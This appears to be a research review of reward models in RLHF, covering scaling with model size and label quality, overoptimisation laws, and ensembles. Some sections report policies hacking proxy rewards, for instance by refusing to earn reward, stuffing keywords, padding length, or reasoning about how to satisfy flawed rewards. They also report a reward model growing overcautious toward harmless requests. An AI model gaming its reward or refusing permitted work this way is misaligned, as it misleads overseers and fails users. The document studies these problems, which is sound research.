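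Factuality depends much more on the labels. When Malik and colleagues trained Llama 8B Instruct on 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o, the reward model scored 75.4 on factuality. Training the same base model on 80,000 pairs from the Skywork collection instead gave a score of only 62.5. With both datasets combined, the choice among 7B and 8B base models changed the factuality score by less than seven points. A base model's factual knowledge evidently has little effect on the score if the preference data doesn't require it.

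### Fifteen million votes

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of model size on a much larger scale. They collected about 15 million preference pairs from StackExchange by pairing answers to the same question and treating the one with more net votes as better. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters and measured the Bradley-Terry loss on three kinds of test sets.

In some tests, the worse response looks good but contains an inserted error or drifts away from the question. On these tests, the loss fell along a power law as the training data grew, for every model size.

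On six tests with objectively right answers, in areas such as code, mathematics and graduate-level science, improvement depended on the model's size. The smallest model didn't improve on any of them. The middle one improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, and the largest improved on all six.

The third group measured subjective preference, using votes from Chatbot Arena (a site where users choose between two chatbots' responses), ratings by trained annotators, and judgements by GPT-4. Here the loss soon stopped falling, or rose, for all three model sizes. The smallest model did worse than the other two, but the 72B model had no clear advantage over the 7B model.

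Results on the first two kinds of test may differ because the tests require different things of a model. Even a small language model can compare a response with the prompt and notice that it is off topic. The hard part is learning not to rely on appearances, and more votes help with that. But a model needs to know some physics to notice that a physics answer is wrong, and votes on answers teach it very little physics. This explanation is an inference from the results, though Wang and colleagues also conclude that larger models are needed to bring out preferences for objective knowledge.

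Their measurements of style support the claim about appearances. Early in training, the model correctly judged 82% of pairs in which voters preferred the longer answer and 57% of pairs in which they preferred the shorter one. Accuracy on the first group then stayed level while accuracy on the second rose slowly. This roughly matches the order in the previous section's invented example, where the model learns a simple rule about length first and a better concept after many more pairs.

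The model's predictions also correlated with length more strongly than the votes did. This gap shrank with more training and with larger base models, so on this measure a larger base model brought the learned score closer to the votes it was trained on.

### Why subjective tests show no trend

Wang and colleagues suspect that the flat subjective results come from the tests. Their reward model cares less and less about length and formatting, but many Arena voters and AI judges like long, well-formatted responses, so the model gets marked down for a bias it has lost. To check this, they calculated an adjusted score difference for each pair:

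adjusted difference = α × (difference in reward) + β × (difference in style)

The style features are length and the numbers of lists, headings and bold passages, and each has its own weight in β. The researchers chose the weights that best fitted the test labels. This in effect gives every reward model the same information about the judges' style preferences, so the comparison measures how well the models judge content.

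After this adjustment, the 72B model did better than the 7B model on the Arena votes and the annotators' ratings, but still slightly worse on the GPT-4 judgements. The effect of the adjustment also grew with model size and training, as it should if the explanation is correct.

The trained annotators' ratings hardly changed after the adjustment for style, so style can't account for the lack of progress on that test. More training data also didn't improve the subjective results, even after the adjustment. Wang and colleagues call this an open question and suggest that StackExchange voters may differ from the judges in other ways too.

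Growing confidence alone may explain part of the rise in the unadjusted loss. Suppose a reward model matches 65% of the labels on a test where people often disagree. If it gives the response it scores higher a probability of 0.65 each time, its average loss is 0.65. If it picks the same responses with a probability of 0.90, its loss rises to 0.87 although its accuracy is unchanged. The weight α corrects for this in the adjusted comparison but not in the main loss curves.

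These results don't indicate whether a reward model learns the intended concept or becomes a human simulator, predicting what its labellers would say. A reward model may fail to reproduce Arena voters' preference for long responses, but it never trained on Arena votes, so this doesn't show that it avoids its own labellers' mistakes. Its labellers were StackExchange users, and its judgments moved closer to theirs. Telling the two possibilities apart would require knowing which StackExchange votes were wrong.

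Scale also worsened results on a test of harmlessness, where the smallest model's loss fell with training, the 7B model's levelled off, and the 72B model's rose. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the reward model growing more cautious about requests that only sound dangerous, such as questions about weapons in a video game. It could still recognise requests that really were harmful.

### Votes on mathematics, and a sudden drop

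Before the main run, Wang and colleagues compared data sources by training Qwen2.5-7B on 800,000 pairs from each. Training on StackExchange gave an average of 71.7 over five benchmark scores, compared with about 62 for Reddit and 63 for Quora. Surprisingly, a version trained only on StackExchange's mathematics board averaged 71.6, although the benchmarks also cover conversation, code and safety. Pairs from Stack Overflow, the programming board, worked about as well.

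Votes on algebra answers can't have taught the model what a helpful conversation or a sensible refusal looks like. The base model must already have had most of those concepts. The votes probably taught it to favour something more general, such as a correct and careful answer to the question asked, which the base model could recognise in other subjects. Wang and colleagues conclude that voters from one community have consistent preferences across subjects.

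These pairs probably help on every benchmark partly because they all teach the same habits about length and layout. Style doesn't seem to explain all of it, since longer answers tend to win votes on many forums, yet Reddit and Quora transferred much less well. StackExchange moderates its content strictly, which may make its votes a better guide to quality. Pairs separated by one or two votes trained almost as good a reward model as pairs separated by more than ten.

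In the main run on the 72B model, the training loss fell suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs, roughly four-fifths of the way through. At the same time, the gradients (which determine how training changes the weights) spiked and then settled. No pair appeared twice in training, so the fall didn't come from memorising repeated examples. Wang and colleagues call it a "moment of epiphany" and suggest that the model had found a more general way of representing preferences.

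That reading goes well beyond the evidence, because the drop occurred in a single run and a loss curve can't show what changed inside the network. Most of the measured benefits also came before the drop. Performance on the subjective tests levelled off at around 3 million pairs. When the reward model was used for best-of-n selection, results peaked at 0.6 million pairs on one common chat benchmark and stopped improving at 10 million on another. Repeating the run with the pairs in a different order would show whether the drop depends on the amount of training or on a particular stretch of data.

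### Larger models need labels to show their advantage

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned ordinary Qwen2.5 models, without the forum training, on three preference datasets of different sizes. The table below directly compares accuracy for the 7B and 72B base models after the adjustment for style. The columns on right answers average eight tests of code, mathematics, knowledge and instruction following.

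| Preference data | Right answers, 7B | Right answers, 72B | Arena votes, 7B | Arena votes, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, about 7,000 pairs | 67.3 | 69.7 | 63.3 | 64.8 |
| UltraFeedback, about 100,000 pairs | 68.1 | 72.2 | 63.2 | 65.1 |
| RLHFlow, about 800,000 pairs | 72.4 | 78.1 | 66.2 | 68.1 |

On tests with right answers, the larger model's lead grows from 2.4 to 5.7 points as the amount of preference data increases. Its lead in predicting Arena votes stays at two points or less. The datasets differ in quality as well as size, so the trend can't be attributed to size alone, but it fits the Falcon results. A large base model has more knowledge, and a reward model trained on a few thousand comparisons uses only part of it.

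Starting from the forum-trained model, by contrast, helped more when the later training set was smaller. It raised the 72B model's accuracy on one mathematics test from 69.9 to 77.2 when followed by training on HelpSteer2, and from 79.4 to 83.0 when followed by training on the much larger RLHFlow set. Earlier training in judging answers partly substitutes for labels, as Askell and colleagues had found, so it helps most when labels are scarce.

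### Small models with better labels

Base-model size seems less important in the results of *Skywork-Reward-V2*, which trained models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 26 million selected pairs. Its 1.7B reward model had a higher average score across seven benchmarks than the best earlier open reward model, which was built on a 70B Llama model.

| Reward model | Average of seven benchmarks | Factuality | Mathematics | Pairs with misleading style |
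|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork on Qwen3-0.6B | 70.9 | 58.2 | 71.6 | 54.8 |
| Skywork on Qwen3-1.7B | 75.2 | 65.8 | 72.7 | 59.7 |
| Skywork on Qwen3-4B | 77.8 | 77.3 | 73.2 | 67.9 |
| Skywork on Qwen3-8B | 79.3 | 79.8 | 77.0 | 70.1 |
| Skywork on Llama-3.2-1B | 72.3 | 60.9 | 59.6 | 57.8 |
| Skywork on Llama-3.2-3B | 77.1 | 76.2 | 69.4 | 67.8 |
| Skywork on Llama-3.1-8B | 85.8 | 84.6 | 77.6 | 86.5 |
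| Earlier model on Llama 70B | 73.8 | 74.1 | 69.9 | 54.0 |

The factuality and mathematics columns come from RewardBench 2. The last column covers the hard pairs from RM-Bench, in which the worse response is better presented.

Within the Skywork series, reward models trained on the same 26 million pairs scored from 58.2 on factuality with the smallest base model to 84.6 with the best. A base model with 0.6 billion parameters can't store many facts, and the labels evidently couldn't make up for that. On mathematics, though, even the smallest Qwen model beat the earlier 70B reward model. The 1.7B model's win over the 70B model does not extend to RewardBench or RewardBench 2, where the older model scored higher.

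Resistance to misleading style depended on both model size and training data. Larger models in the series were less affected by misleading style, in line with the StackExchange results, but the earlier 70B model did worse than the smallest Skywork model. Model family also had a large effect. At 8 billion parameters, Llama scored 6.5 points higher than Qwen3 on average, which is more than Qwen3 improved between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. Ahrabian and colleagues had found Qwen2.5-7B ahead of Llama-3.1-8B, so no family is best for every dataset and model generation.

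The researchers stress data quality. Adding 12 million unselected pairs didn't improve their starting reward model, but about 290,000 selected pairs were enough for an 8B model to beat the earlier 70B one. Of the selection methods they compared, human checking gave the largest improvement, and it worked best when annotators could use search engines and run code. The small models' success is therefore weaker evidence about inheritance, since some of their knowledge may have come from the labels. The 26 million labels could carry up to about 3 megabytes of information, about 400 times as much as the summary comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues.

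Other recent work finds that accuracy keeps rising with model size, but often by smaller amounts. *CodeScaler* (2026) reports RM-Bench scores of 78.8, 82.9 and 84.1 for code reward models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The 4B model beat an 8B Skywork model, which scored 81.5. *SoliReward* (2025) tests reward models for generated video. Increasing their size from 1 to 8 billion parameters raised accuracy by up to five points on out-of-distribution data and by much less on data similar to the training data. Increasing it to 14 billion added little, and the gap in scores between good and bad videos shrank, which the researchers take as a possible sign of overfitting.

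*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) measured the quality of the trained policy instead of accuracy on test pairs. Larger reward models, up to 14 billion parameters, generally produced a better 4-billion-parameter policy. But among the reward models that reasoned in writing before giving a verdict, the 8B model did slightly better than the 14B one.

### What the benchmarks can miss

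A high correlation between capability tests and reward-model benchmarks is partly expected because they test some of the same skills. Choosing between a working program and a broken one, for example, is a coding test in another format. When a reward model built on a base model that is good at code picks the working program, it has inherited a skill. That result is much less informative about how the reward model will weigh accuracy against flattery, or caution against usefulness, where no program or answer key can settle which response is better.

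Planted errors may also be easier to catch than real ones. When Malik and colleagues built the factuality test, they tried wrong responses from models told to make subtle mistakes and wrong responses from models given no such instruction. Reward models did worse on the natural mistakes. The steady progress on planted flaws in the StackExchange experiment may therefore overstate progress on the errors a policy would make.

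The reference answers also have limits. For RewardBench, Ahrabian and colleagues took 50 of the pairs that their ten best models most often got wrong and asked doctoral students to judge them. The students agreed with the benchmark 98% of the time, so the mistakes were the reward models'. RewardBench 2 bases its factuality labels mainly on agreement between two language models, GPT-4o and Claude, with spot checks by people. It discarded about 30% of the items because the two models disagreed. If both models make the same factual error, the test marks the false answer as correct, and a reward model that makes the same error gets the point.

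The source of the test responses can also affect comparisons between base models. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank responses from eight language models to 977 prompts, and found that each tended to rank responses from its own base model, or close relatives, somewhat higher than other reward models did. A benchmark with responses from only one family could therefore favour reward models from that family, which is why RewardBench 2 uses responses from 20 models. Even a perfectly balanced set of pairs would test reward models only on existing responses, and some of the highest scorers on RewardBench 2 worked poorly when used to train a policy.

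## What happens when a policy is optimised against larger and smaller reward models

Gao and colleagues directly tested how well proxy reward models of different sizes remain reliable when a policy is optimised against them, which accuracy on existing responses can't measure. They used a large reward model in place of human labellers.

### The gold-and-proxy experiment

The gold reward model was the 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project. Its labels always marked the higher-scoring of two responses as the better one, so they contained no random noise. The proxies had 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Each was trained on 90,000 labels and then used to optimise the same 1.2-billion-parameter policy, so only the size of the proxy varied. All the proxies came from the GPT-3 series, so size stands in here for how much a base model has learned.

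One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When a proxy with 12 million parameters picked the best of 10 responses, the result was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. When it picked the best of 100, the result was a sentence about the swirling air in a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34.

### Two laws

Results for single prompts jump around like this, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and fitted one formula for each method:

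best-of-n: gain in gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain in gold reward = d(α − β ln d)

A larger α makes the gold reward rise faster at first, and a larger β bends the curve down sooner. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data with up to 1,000 samples, then tested it with up to 60,000, and its predictions held up. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at the very start, so it can't be right there.

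It isn't obvious why the gold reward should ever fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions centred on zero. The expected gold score of a response is then

proxy score × variance of gold / (variance of gold + variance of noise)

If the noise has a third of the variance of the gold score, each extra point of proxy reward brings 0.75 points of gold reward, so gold reward keeps rising. It falls only if the proxy's errors grow as the policy moves away from the training data. For example, longer answers may be better within the training data, and a proxy that learns this may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues think that such out-of-distribution errors account for most of β.

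Errors in the proxy don't always produce a peak. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every score. All its scores are wrong, yet best-of-n still picks the right response every time. Errors do damage when they favour the responses that optimisation is likely to find.

### What a larger reward model changes

For both methods, β fell smoothly and roughly linearly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. α also changed smoothly with proxy size in best-of-n, while a single value fitted every size in reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues interpret the fall in β as a gain in robustness.

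If α is fixed, even a modest fall in β raises the peak of the best-of-n curve and moves it to a larger d. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero and the gain is α²/(4β). The table uses invented coefficients, with α at 1 in both rows, and converts d into a number of samples with the usual best-of-n formula.

| β | d at the peak | Samples at the peak | Gain at the peak | Gain at d = 3 (about 22,000 samples) |
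|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.0 | about 150 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.20 | 2.5 | about 1,400 | 1.25 | 1.20 |

Cutting β by a fifth raises the best achievable gain by a quarter, and a developer can draw over nine times as many samples before quality starts to fall. Both curves still fall eventually, so on this evidence a larger reward model delays overoptimisation but does not prevent it.

In reinforcement learning, the peak is at ln d = α/β − 1, and the gain there is βd. With α at 1, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5 and raises the gain from 1.36 to 1.79. These distances can't be compared with those for best-of-n, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence for the same improvement.

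In these experiments, adding a KL penalty to limit the policy's drift did not substitute for a better reward model. The penalty raised the proxy score the policy reached at a given distance from its starting point, but not the gold score. Its effect on the gold score was much like stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

They also asked whether larger reward models are more robust in ways that a held-out test would miss. They guessed that two reward models with the same loss on unseen comparisons would withstand optimisation equally well, even if one was a large model trained on few labels and the other a small model trained on many. The best-of-1,000 results weakly supported this. If the guess is right, a richer base model makes the objective more robust only by making it more accurate, with no separate benefit from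 better concepts. The finding might not carry over to public benchmarks, though, because the test pairs came from the same policy and labeller as the training pairs.

The basic pattern also appears with newer models. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* describes a policy and a judge with 4 billion parameters each, where the judge reasons in writing before giving its verdict. Between training steps 320 and 460, the judge's rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while the policy's gold rating fell from 803 to 502. With a judge that had no special training for the task, the policy's gold rating reached only 542, but it was still at that level at step 460. Training the judge raised the peak gold rating a great deal, but the whole benefit was gone by step 460.

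### How the labels limit the gain

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data raised the gold reward, but they found no clean law for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the policy may use, the gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of ln M and K)

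Both limits follow from treating optimisation as a search for the best of many random draws. The best of N draws from a normal distribution lies about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, so a developer can't use the labels to identify anything better than the best of these responses. A policy that drifts by K can't raise its average reward by more than √(2K) standard deviations, however informative the labels are. A developer should therefore allow more drift as the dataset grows, but only in proportion to ln M.

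To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model built on Llama as the gold standard. They trained proxies from Qwen3 pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, using 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Each prompt had 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. For each proxy, they then found the highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach with up to 8,192 samples.

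More data helps, but with steeply diminishing returns. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(ln M) rises from 2.53 to 3.55, an increase of 40% for 500 times the data. Another doubling would add less than 3%. The predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward for the smallest proxy, 98.9% for the middle one and 97.2% for the largest. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm of M fitted almost equally well, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for the square root. When the researchers added enough noise to change a third of the labels, the curves fitted a little less closely but kept their shape.

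The law has two constants, fitted separately for each proxy, which set the curve's height and steepness. It has no term for the proxy's size. A richer base model could change either constant, and good fits at all three sizes don't show which size leads to the most gold reward.

The theory also leaves out most of what a base model contributes. It gives every response an independent random reward, so a label on one response carries no information about any other. In a real reward model, a label that penalises one factual error can lower the scores of many responses with similar errors, because the base model represents what they have in common. The bound therefore describes a learner with no prior concepts, and the good fit doesn't show that the bound also applies to a learner with rich ones.

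### Smaller models lean harder on length

The laws describe how errors grow but not what the errors are. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found one concrete difference between small and large models. They studied DPO and two related methods, in which the policy itself supplies an implicit score for each response:

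implicit score = β × log(probability under the trained policy / probability under the original)

The researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β, which controls how strictly training keeps the policy close to the original model. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. The 1B model drifted furthest from the original model and began to overoptimise almost immediately. The 6.9B model was less prone to this, and hardly overoptimised with one of the three methods.

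Rafailov and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in the log-probability ratio they could predict from the length of a summary alone. Length predicted far more of it for the 1B model than for the two larger ones. All three models also relied more on length when training kept them close to the original. The researchers suggest that a model with limited capacity, or little room to change, relies on simple features of the preference data. That fits the earlier invented example about how hard different features are to encode, since a weak base model has few easily encoded alternatives to a rule about length.

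Length can't be the whole explanation, because the 2.8B model still overoptimised with a length penalty, although the penalty changed its curves. The experiment also can't separate the effect of a better objective from that of a better policy, because a single network serves as both and changing its size changes both.

Among models of the same size, the accuracy of the implicit score had no visible relationship with summary quality. One method showed a weak link overall, but only because larger models had more accurate scores and wrote better summaries.

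### Why a more accurate reward model can teach worse

A reward model affects how fast a policy learns as well as what it learns. Razin, Wang and colleagues proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training arbitrarily slow. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on the distances between them, because it adjusts the probability of a response according to how far its score lies from the policy's average. If a policy's three most likely responses score 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, the order may be exactly right, but training will change the policy only very slowly.

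The minimum training time for a given improvement depends on reward variance, the variance of the scores over the responses a policy is likely to produce. This minimum grows with the cube root of 1/variance, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises it about tenfold.

The researchers tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy, using an existing reward model in place of the true reward. They trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of responses and made a sixth by moving the true scores closer together without changing their order.

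| Reward used for training | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|
| Five trained proxies | 59% to 66% | 0.31 to 0.63 |
| True reward | 100% | 0.26 |
| True reward, squeezed together | 100% | 0.11 |

Training against the squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training against less accurate proxies. For the first couple of passes through the data, training against one proxy raised the true reward more than training against the true reward did. After one pass, improvement in the true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' responses. A measure that combined variance with accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

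This result is about how fast policies improve. In longer runs, policies trained on the proxies stopped improving sooner, and their true reward could fall. Policies trained on accurate reward models also tended to drift less in reaching a given true reward. In best-of-n, where only the order of the scores matters, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. A larger reward model may therefore still be the better objective even if it produces a disappointing policy after a short training run.

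Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so no reward model is best for training every policy. Razin and colleagues confirmed this with four public reward models and several policies from the Pythia and Llama families. One reward model, built on a small Gemma model, produced widely spread scores for every policy and the fastest rise in proxy reward. But it was also inaccurate, and the true reward rose little.

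*When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, a follow-up with some of the same authors, classifies reward model errors by their effect on training. A policy can get stuck on a mediocre response that starts out more likely than the best one, so a reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre response a low score can speed up learning. Errors on responses the policy almost never produces have little effect. Accuracy measures that weight mistakes by their likely harm usually predicted the trained policy's quality better than plain accuracy did, though sometimes still weakly. How much an inherited blind spot matters may therefore depend on whether it affects the scores of responses the policy usually produces.

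### The size of the policy

Developers often build the policy and the reward model from models of similar size, which makes the effects of policy size and reward model size hard to tell apart. Gao and colleagues isolated the effect of policy size by optimising policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy reward model. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, it did not exploit the proxy any faster. Both policies reached their peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward.

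Larger policies also gained less in a study at a much greater scale. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained policies with 9 to 200 billion parameters against one reward model with 32 billion. The average improvement on reasoning benchmarks fell from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for the largest.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) isolated policy size even more cleanly, because its main rewards were fixed rules with no base model. The policies, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, answered questions about images and had to refuse the risky ones. The crudest rule scored only the form of the output and made refusing an easy way to earn reward. A second rule also checked for keywords from a reference answer. A much larger model then judged whether each response showed reward hacking and whether it was worse than the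 policy's response before reinforcement learning.

| Policy size | Reward hacking, crude rule | Reward hacking, rule with answer check |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% |

Reward hacking decreased with policy size under both rules but didn't disappear. Under the crude rule, 54.9% of the 32B policy's responses were worse than before training. Whether training improved the policy on average depended more on the reward than on a 16-fold increase in policy size. With the answer check, even the 2B policy improved on average, while the 32B policy never did under the crude rule.

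A third rule increased hacking at every size, even though it sounded better. It also checked for words describing the image, which a policy could satisfy by mentioning objects without using what the picture showed.

Other evidence on capable policies is mixed. In *SpecBench* (2026), which compares coding agents' results on visible and hidden tests, the gap between the two was smaller for stronger models but never zero. But Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) observed in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* that larger models trained on flawed rewards began to reason explicitly about the reward and how to satisfy it. A more capable policy needs shortcuts less but is better at finding them, so the net effect probably depends on how hard the honest solution is. Gao and colleagues warned that their laws might break down once policies could deliberately manipulate a proxy, which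 their own policies were too weak to do.

### Errors the gold reward cannot reveal

The main objection to these experiments is that the gold reward comes from a model with its own faults. In the riddle about holes and water, the best of 30,000 responses described a pothole that lets water in and damages passing vehicles. The gold model scored it 0.55, higher than the 0.48 it gave the correct answer, "A sponge".

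Comparing the proxy reward with the gold reward cannot detect errors that both models share. Suppose optimisation raises the proxy reward by 3 points and the gold reward by 2, so the experimenter measures one point of overoptimisation. If 1.2 points of the rise in gold reward come from a shared error, true quality has improved by only 0.8 points. Similar pretraining is a likely source of such errors, and the gold model and the proxies in Gao and colleagues' experiment all belonged to the GPT-3 family.

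Some of the fall in β with size may come from larger proxies sharing more of the gold model's mistakes, since a GPT-3 model with 3 billion parameters presumably resembles the 6-billion-parameter gold model more closely than one with 3 million does. A proxy that imitated the gold model perfectly would show no overoptimisation, just as a perfect human simulator would agree with every label. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setting leaves out the mismatch between labels and what people want, and that correlation between reward models might limit how well the results transfer. Aouad and colleagues reduced the problem by pairing Qwen proxies with a gold model built on Llama, but models from different developers still learn from much of the same public text.

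The design also becomes harder to use as reward models improve, because the gold model has to be more capable than the proxy. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) used an 8B reward model as the gold standard for its smaller proxies, but switched to GPT-4.1 Nano for proxies with about 3 billion parameters. For a reward model built on the strongest base model available, there is no stronger model to switch to.

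Tasks with answer keys avoid the problem because they don't need a gold model. Hou and colleagues trained reward models with 9 and 32 billion parameters on the same data and used each to train the same 9B policy. Across five benchmarks of mathematics, code, science and general knowledge, the policy's average score rose from 50.7 to 52.3 with the smaller reward model and to 53.5 with the larger. When the policy sampled 16 responses per prompt in training instead of four, the larger model's lead shrank from 1.2 points to 0.6. The larger model's advantage was much clearer when the reward models were used only to pick the best of several responses, so reinforcement learning passed on only part of that advantage to the policy.

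On AlignBench, a test of general chat quality, the policy trained with the smaller reward model did clearly better. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger reward model may have overfitted noise in the preference labels. That would fit the worry that a richer base model learns its labellers' quirks more exactly, but Hou and colleagues didn't test the explanation, for instance by retraining both reward models on cleaner labels.

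## Errors shared by reward models with the same pretraining

Two reward models can make the same mistake because they learned from the same labels or because their base models had the same fault. Telling these causes apart requires pretraining several base models that differ in a controlled way, which is expensive. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) did this in *Helping or Herding?* with T5, an older Google language model that learns by filling in gaps in web text.

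### Twenty-five reward models from five pretraining runs

The researchers pretrained five T5 models at each of three sizes. Models of the same size had the same architecture and learned from the same collection of web pages. They differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the sample of pages the model sees. For each task, the researchers then fine-tuned each model five times on the same preference data with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size.

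These reward models have similar accuracy on familiar data. The 25 largest averaged 71.4% on held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points, and 69.2% on chatbot conversations, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

The differences appeared when each reward model picked the best of 64 summaries and the other reward models scored its pick.

| Size | Score before selection | Pick scored by the model that chose it | By models from the same pretraining run | By models from other pretraining runs |
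|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 0.60 | 1.99 | 1.91 | 1.71 |
| 770 million | 0.79 | 2.91 | 2.74 | 2.35 |
| 3 billion | 0.67 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

When a reward model is used to pick summaries by best-of-n, it scores them higher than other reward models do, because best-of-n selects partly for that model's errors. Reward models from the same pretraining run share many of those errors. Reward models from other pretraining runs score the same summaries clearly lower, even though they were trained on the same labels.

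The gap does not close as models get larger. The improvement measured with reward models from other runs was about 80% of that measured with the choosing model at 220 million parameters, and about 76% at 3 billion. In the conversation data, the total gap stayed at 0.33 to 0.36, but the difference between same-run and other-run scores fell from 0.23 to 0.13 as size grew, so more of the disagreement between the larger models came from fine-tuning.

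Eisenstein and colleagues describe this as underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if the models it produces do equally well on data like the training data but behave differently on other data. Random differences in pretraining partly determine which of the rules that fit the labels a reward model learns. When scoring 16 summaries, two of the largest reward models ranked the same one highest 57% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 40% of the time if they didn't. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement by moving the policy's outputs away from the preference data.

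Most of the improvement carried over between runs, so the base models had evidently learned similar notions of a good summary, which is consistent with Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis. But these notions differed slightly, even though the models shared an architecture and corpus.

### What averaging gains

Averaging the scores of several reward models, called an ensemble, should help if the models make different mistakes, because the others will not overrate a response that one of them overrates. Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles of five reward models from one pretraining run with ensembles of five from separate runs. The table shows how often, across prompts, a larger T5 reward model scored the summary that the ensemble rated best of 64 higher than an ordinary one.

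| Size of each member | Single reward model | Five fine-tuning runs | Five pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |

Varying the pretraining more than doubled the gain at every model size. Together, five 770-million-parameter models from separate pretraining runs did about as well as one 3-billion-parameter model. On conversations, the largest models gained less from separate pretraining. One model scored 77.9%, five from separate fine-tuning runs scored 80.5%, and five from separate pretraining runs scored 81.6%.

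In reinforcement learning on summaries, separate pretraining helped a great deal at 770 million parameters. With the weakest KL penalty, the policy's final score was 1.43 with a single reward model, 1.56 with an ensemble of five that shared pretraining but were fine-tuned separately, and 2.04 with an ensemble of five that were pretrained separately. At 3 billion parameters, both ensembles reached about 2.4, compared with 1.7 for a single model. At 220 million, the policy overoptimised even the ensemble with separate pretraining.

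The T5 model that judged these results was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it could share their errors. The evaluation showed more reward hacking when the judge was Google's PaLM 2, which had not been trained on that data.

### Mistakes that every member makes

Some hacks persisted because all five reward models in the ensemble rewarded them. In the conversation data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were lists, but after training against the ensemble, roughly 50% of the policies' responses were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries of news articles became shorter and left out numbers.

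These hacks probably have different causes. Preferred Reddit summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones, so every member could have learned to favour length from the labels. A short summary with no numbers has fewer chances to be wrong, so any reward for consistency alone would favour it. The preference for lists is the most likely to be inherited from pretraining, because lists were equally common among preferred and rejected responses. But the labels might still favour some other feature that lists happen to have.

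The experiment cannot detect faults that all five pretraining runs share. Its gap therefore measures only the effect of chance differences between the runs, and the full influence of pretraining could be much larger.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, set out the arithmetic. If J reward models have errors of equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, then

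variance of the averaged error = variance of one model's error × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

With a correlation of 0.4, five models cut the variance by 48%, and no number of models can cut it by more than 60%. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that an ensemble converges on the true reward as it grows if its members are independent approximations of that reward. Reward models with a common fault don't meet this condition, because they are all off in the same direction.

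Disagreement between ensemble members does not signal a shared error either. Afrin and Shihab prove that no statistic calculated from the scores alone can reveal a shared error, so detecting one requires outside evidence of quality.

### Newer tests of the same idea

T5 models of this size are tiny by current standards, but more recent studies have tested parts of the design on other models. The most similar is *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, by Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), although it tested language models, not reward models. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each model's instruction data, with three seeds per combination. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with "90% survival" to one with "10% mortality". Models with the same pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same instruction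 data, and the same was true for versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. The pretrained models differed in both architecture and corpus, so the study doesn't show which of the two mattered.

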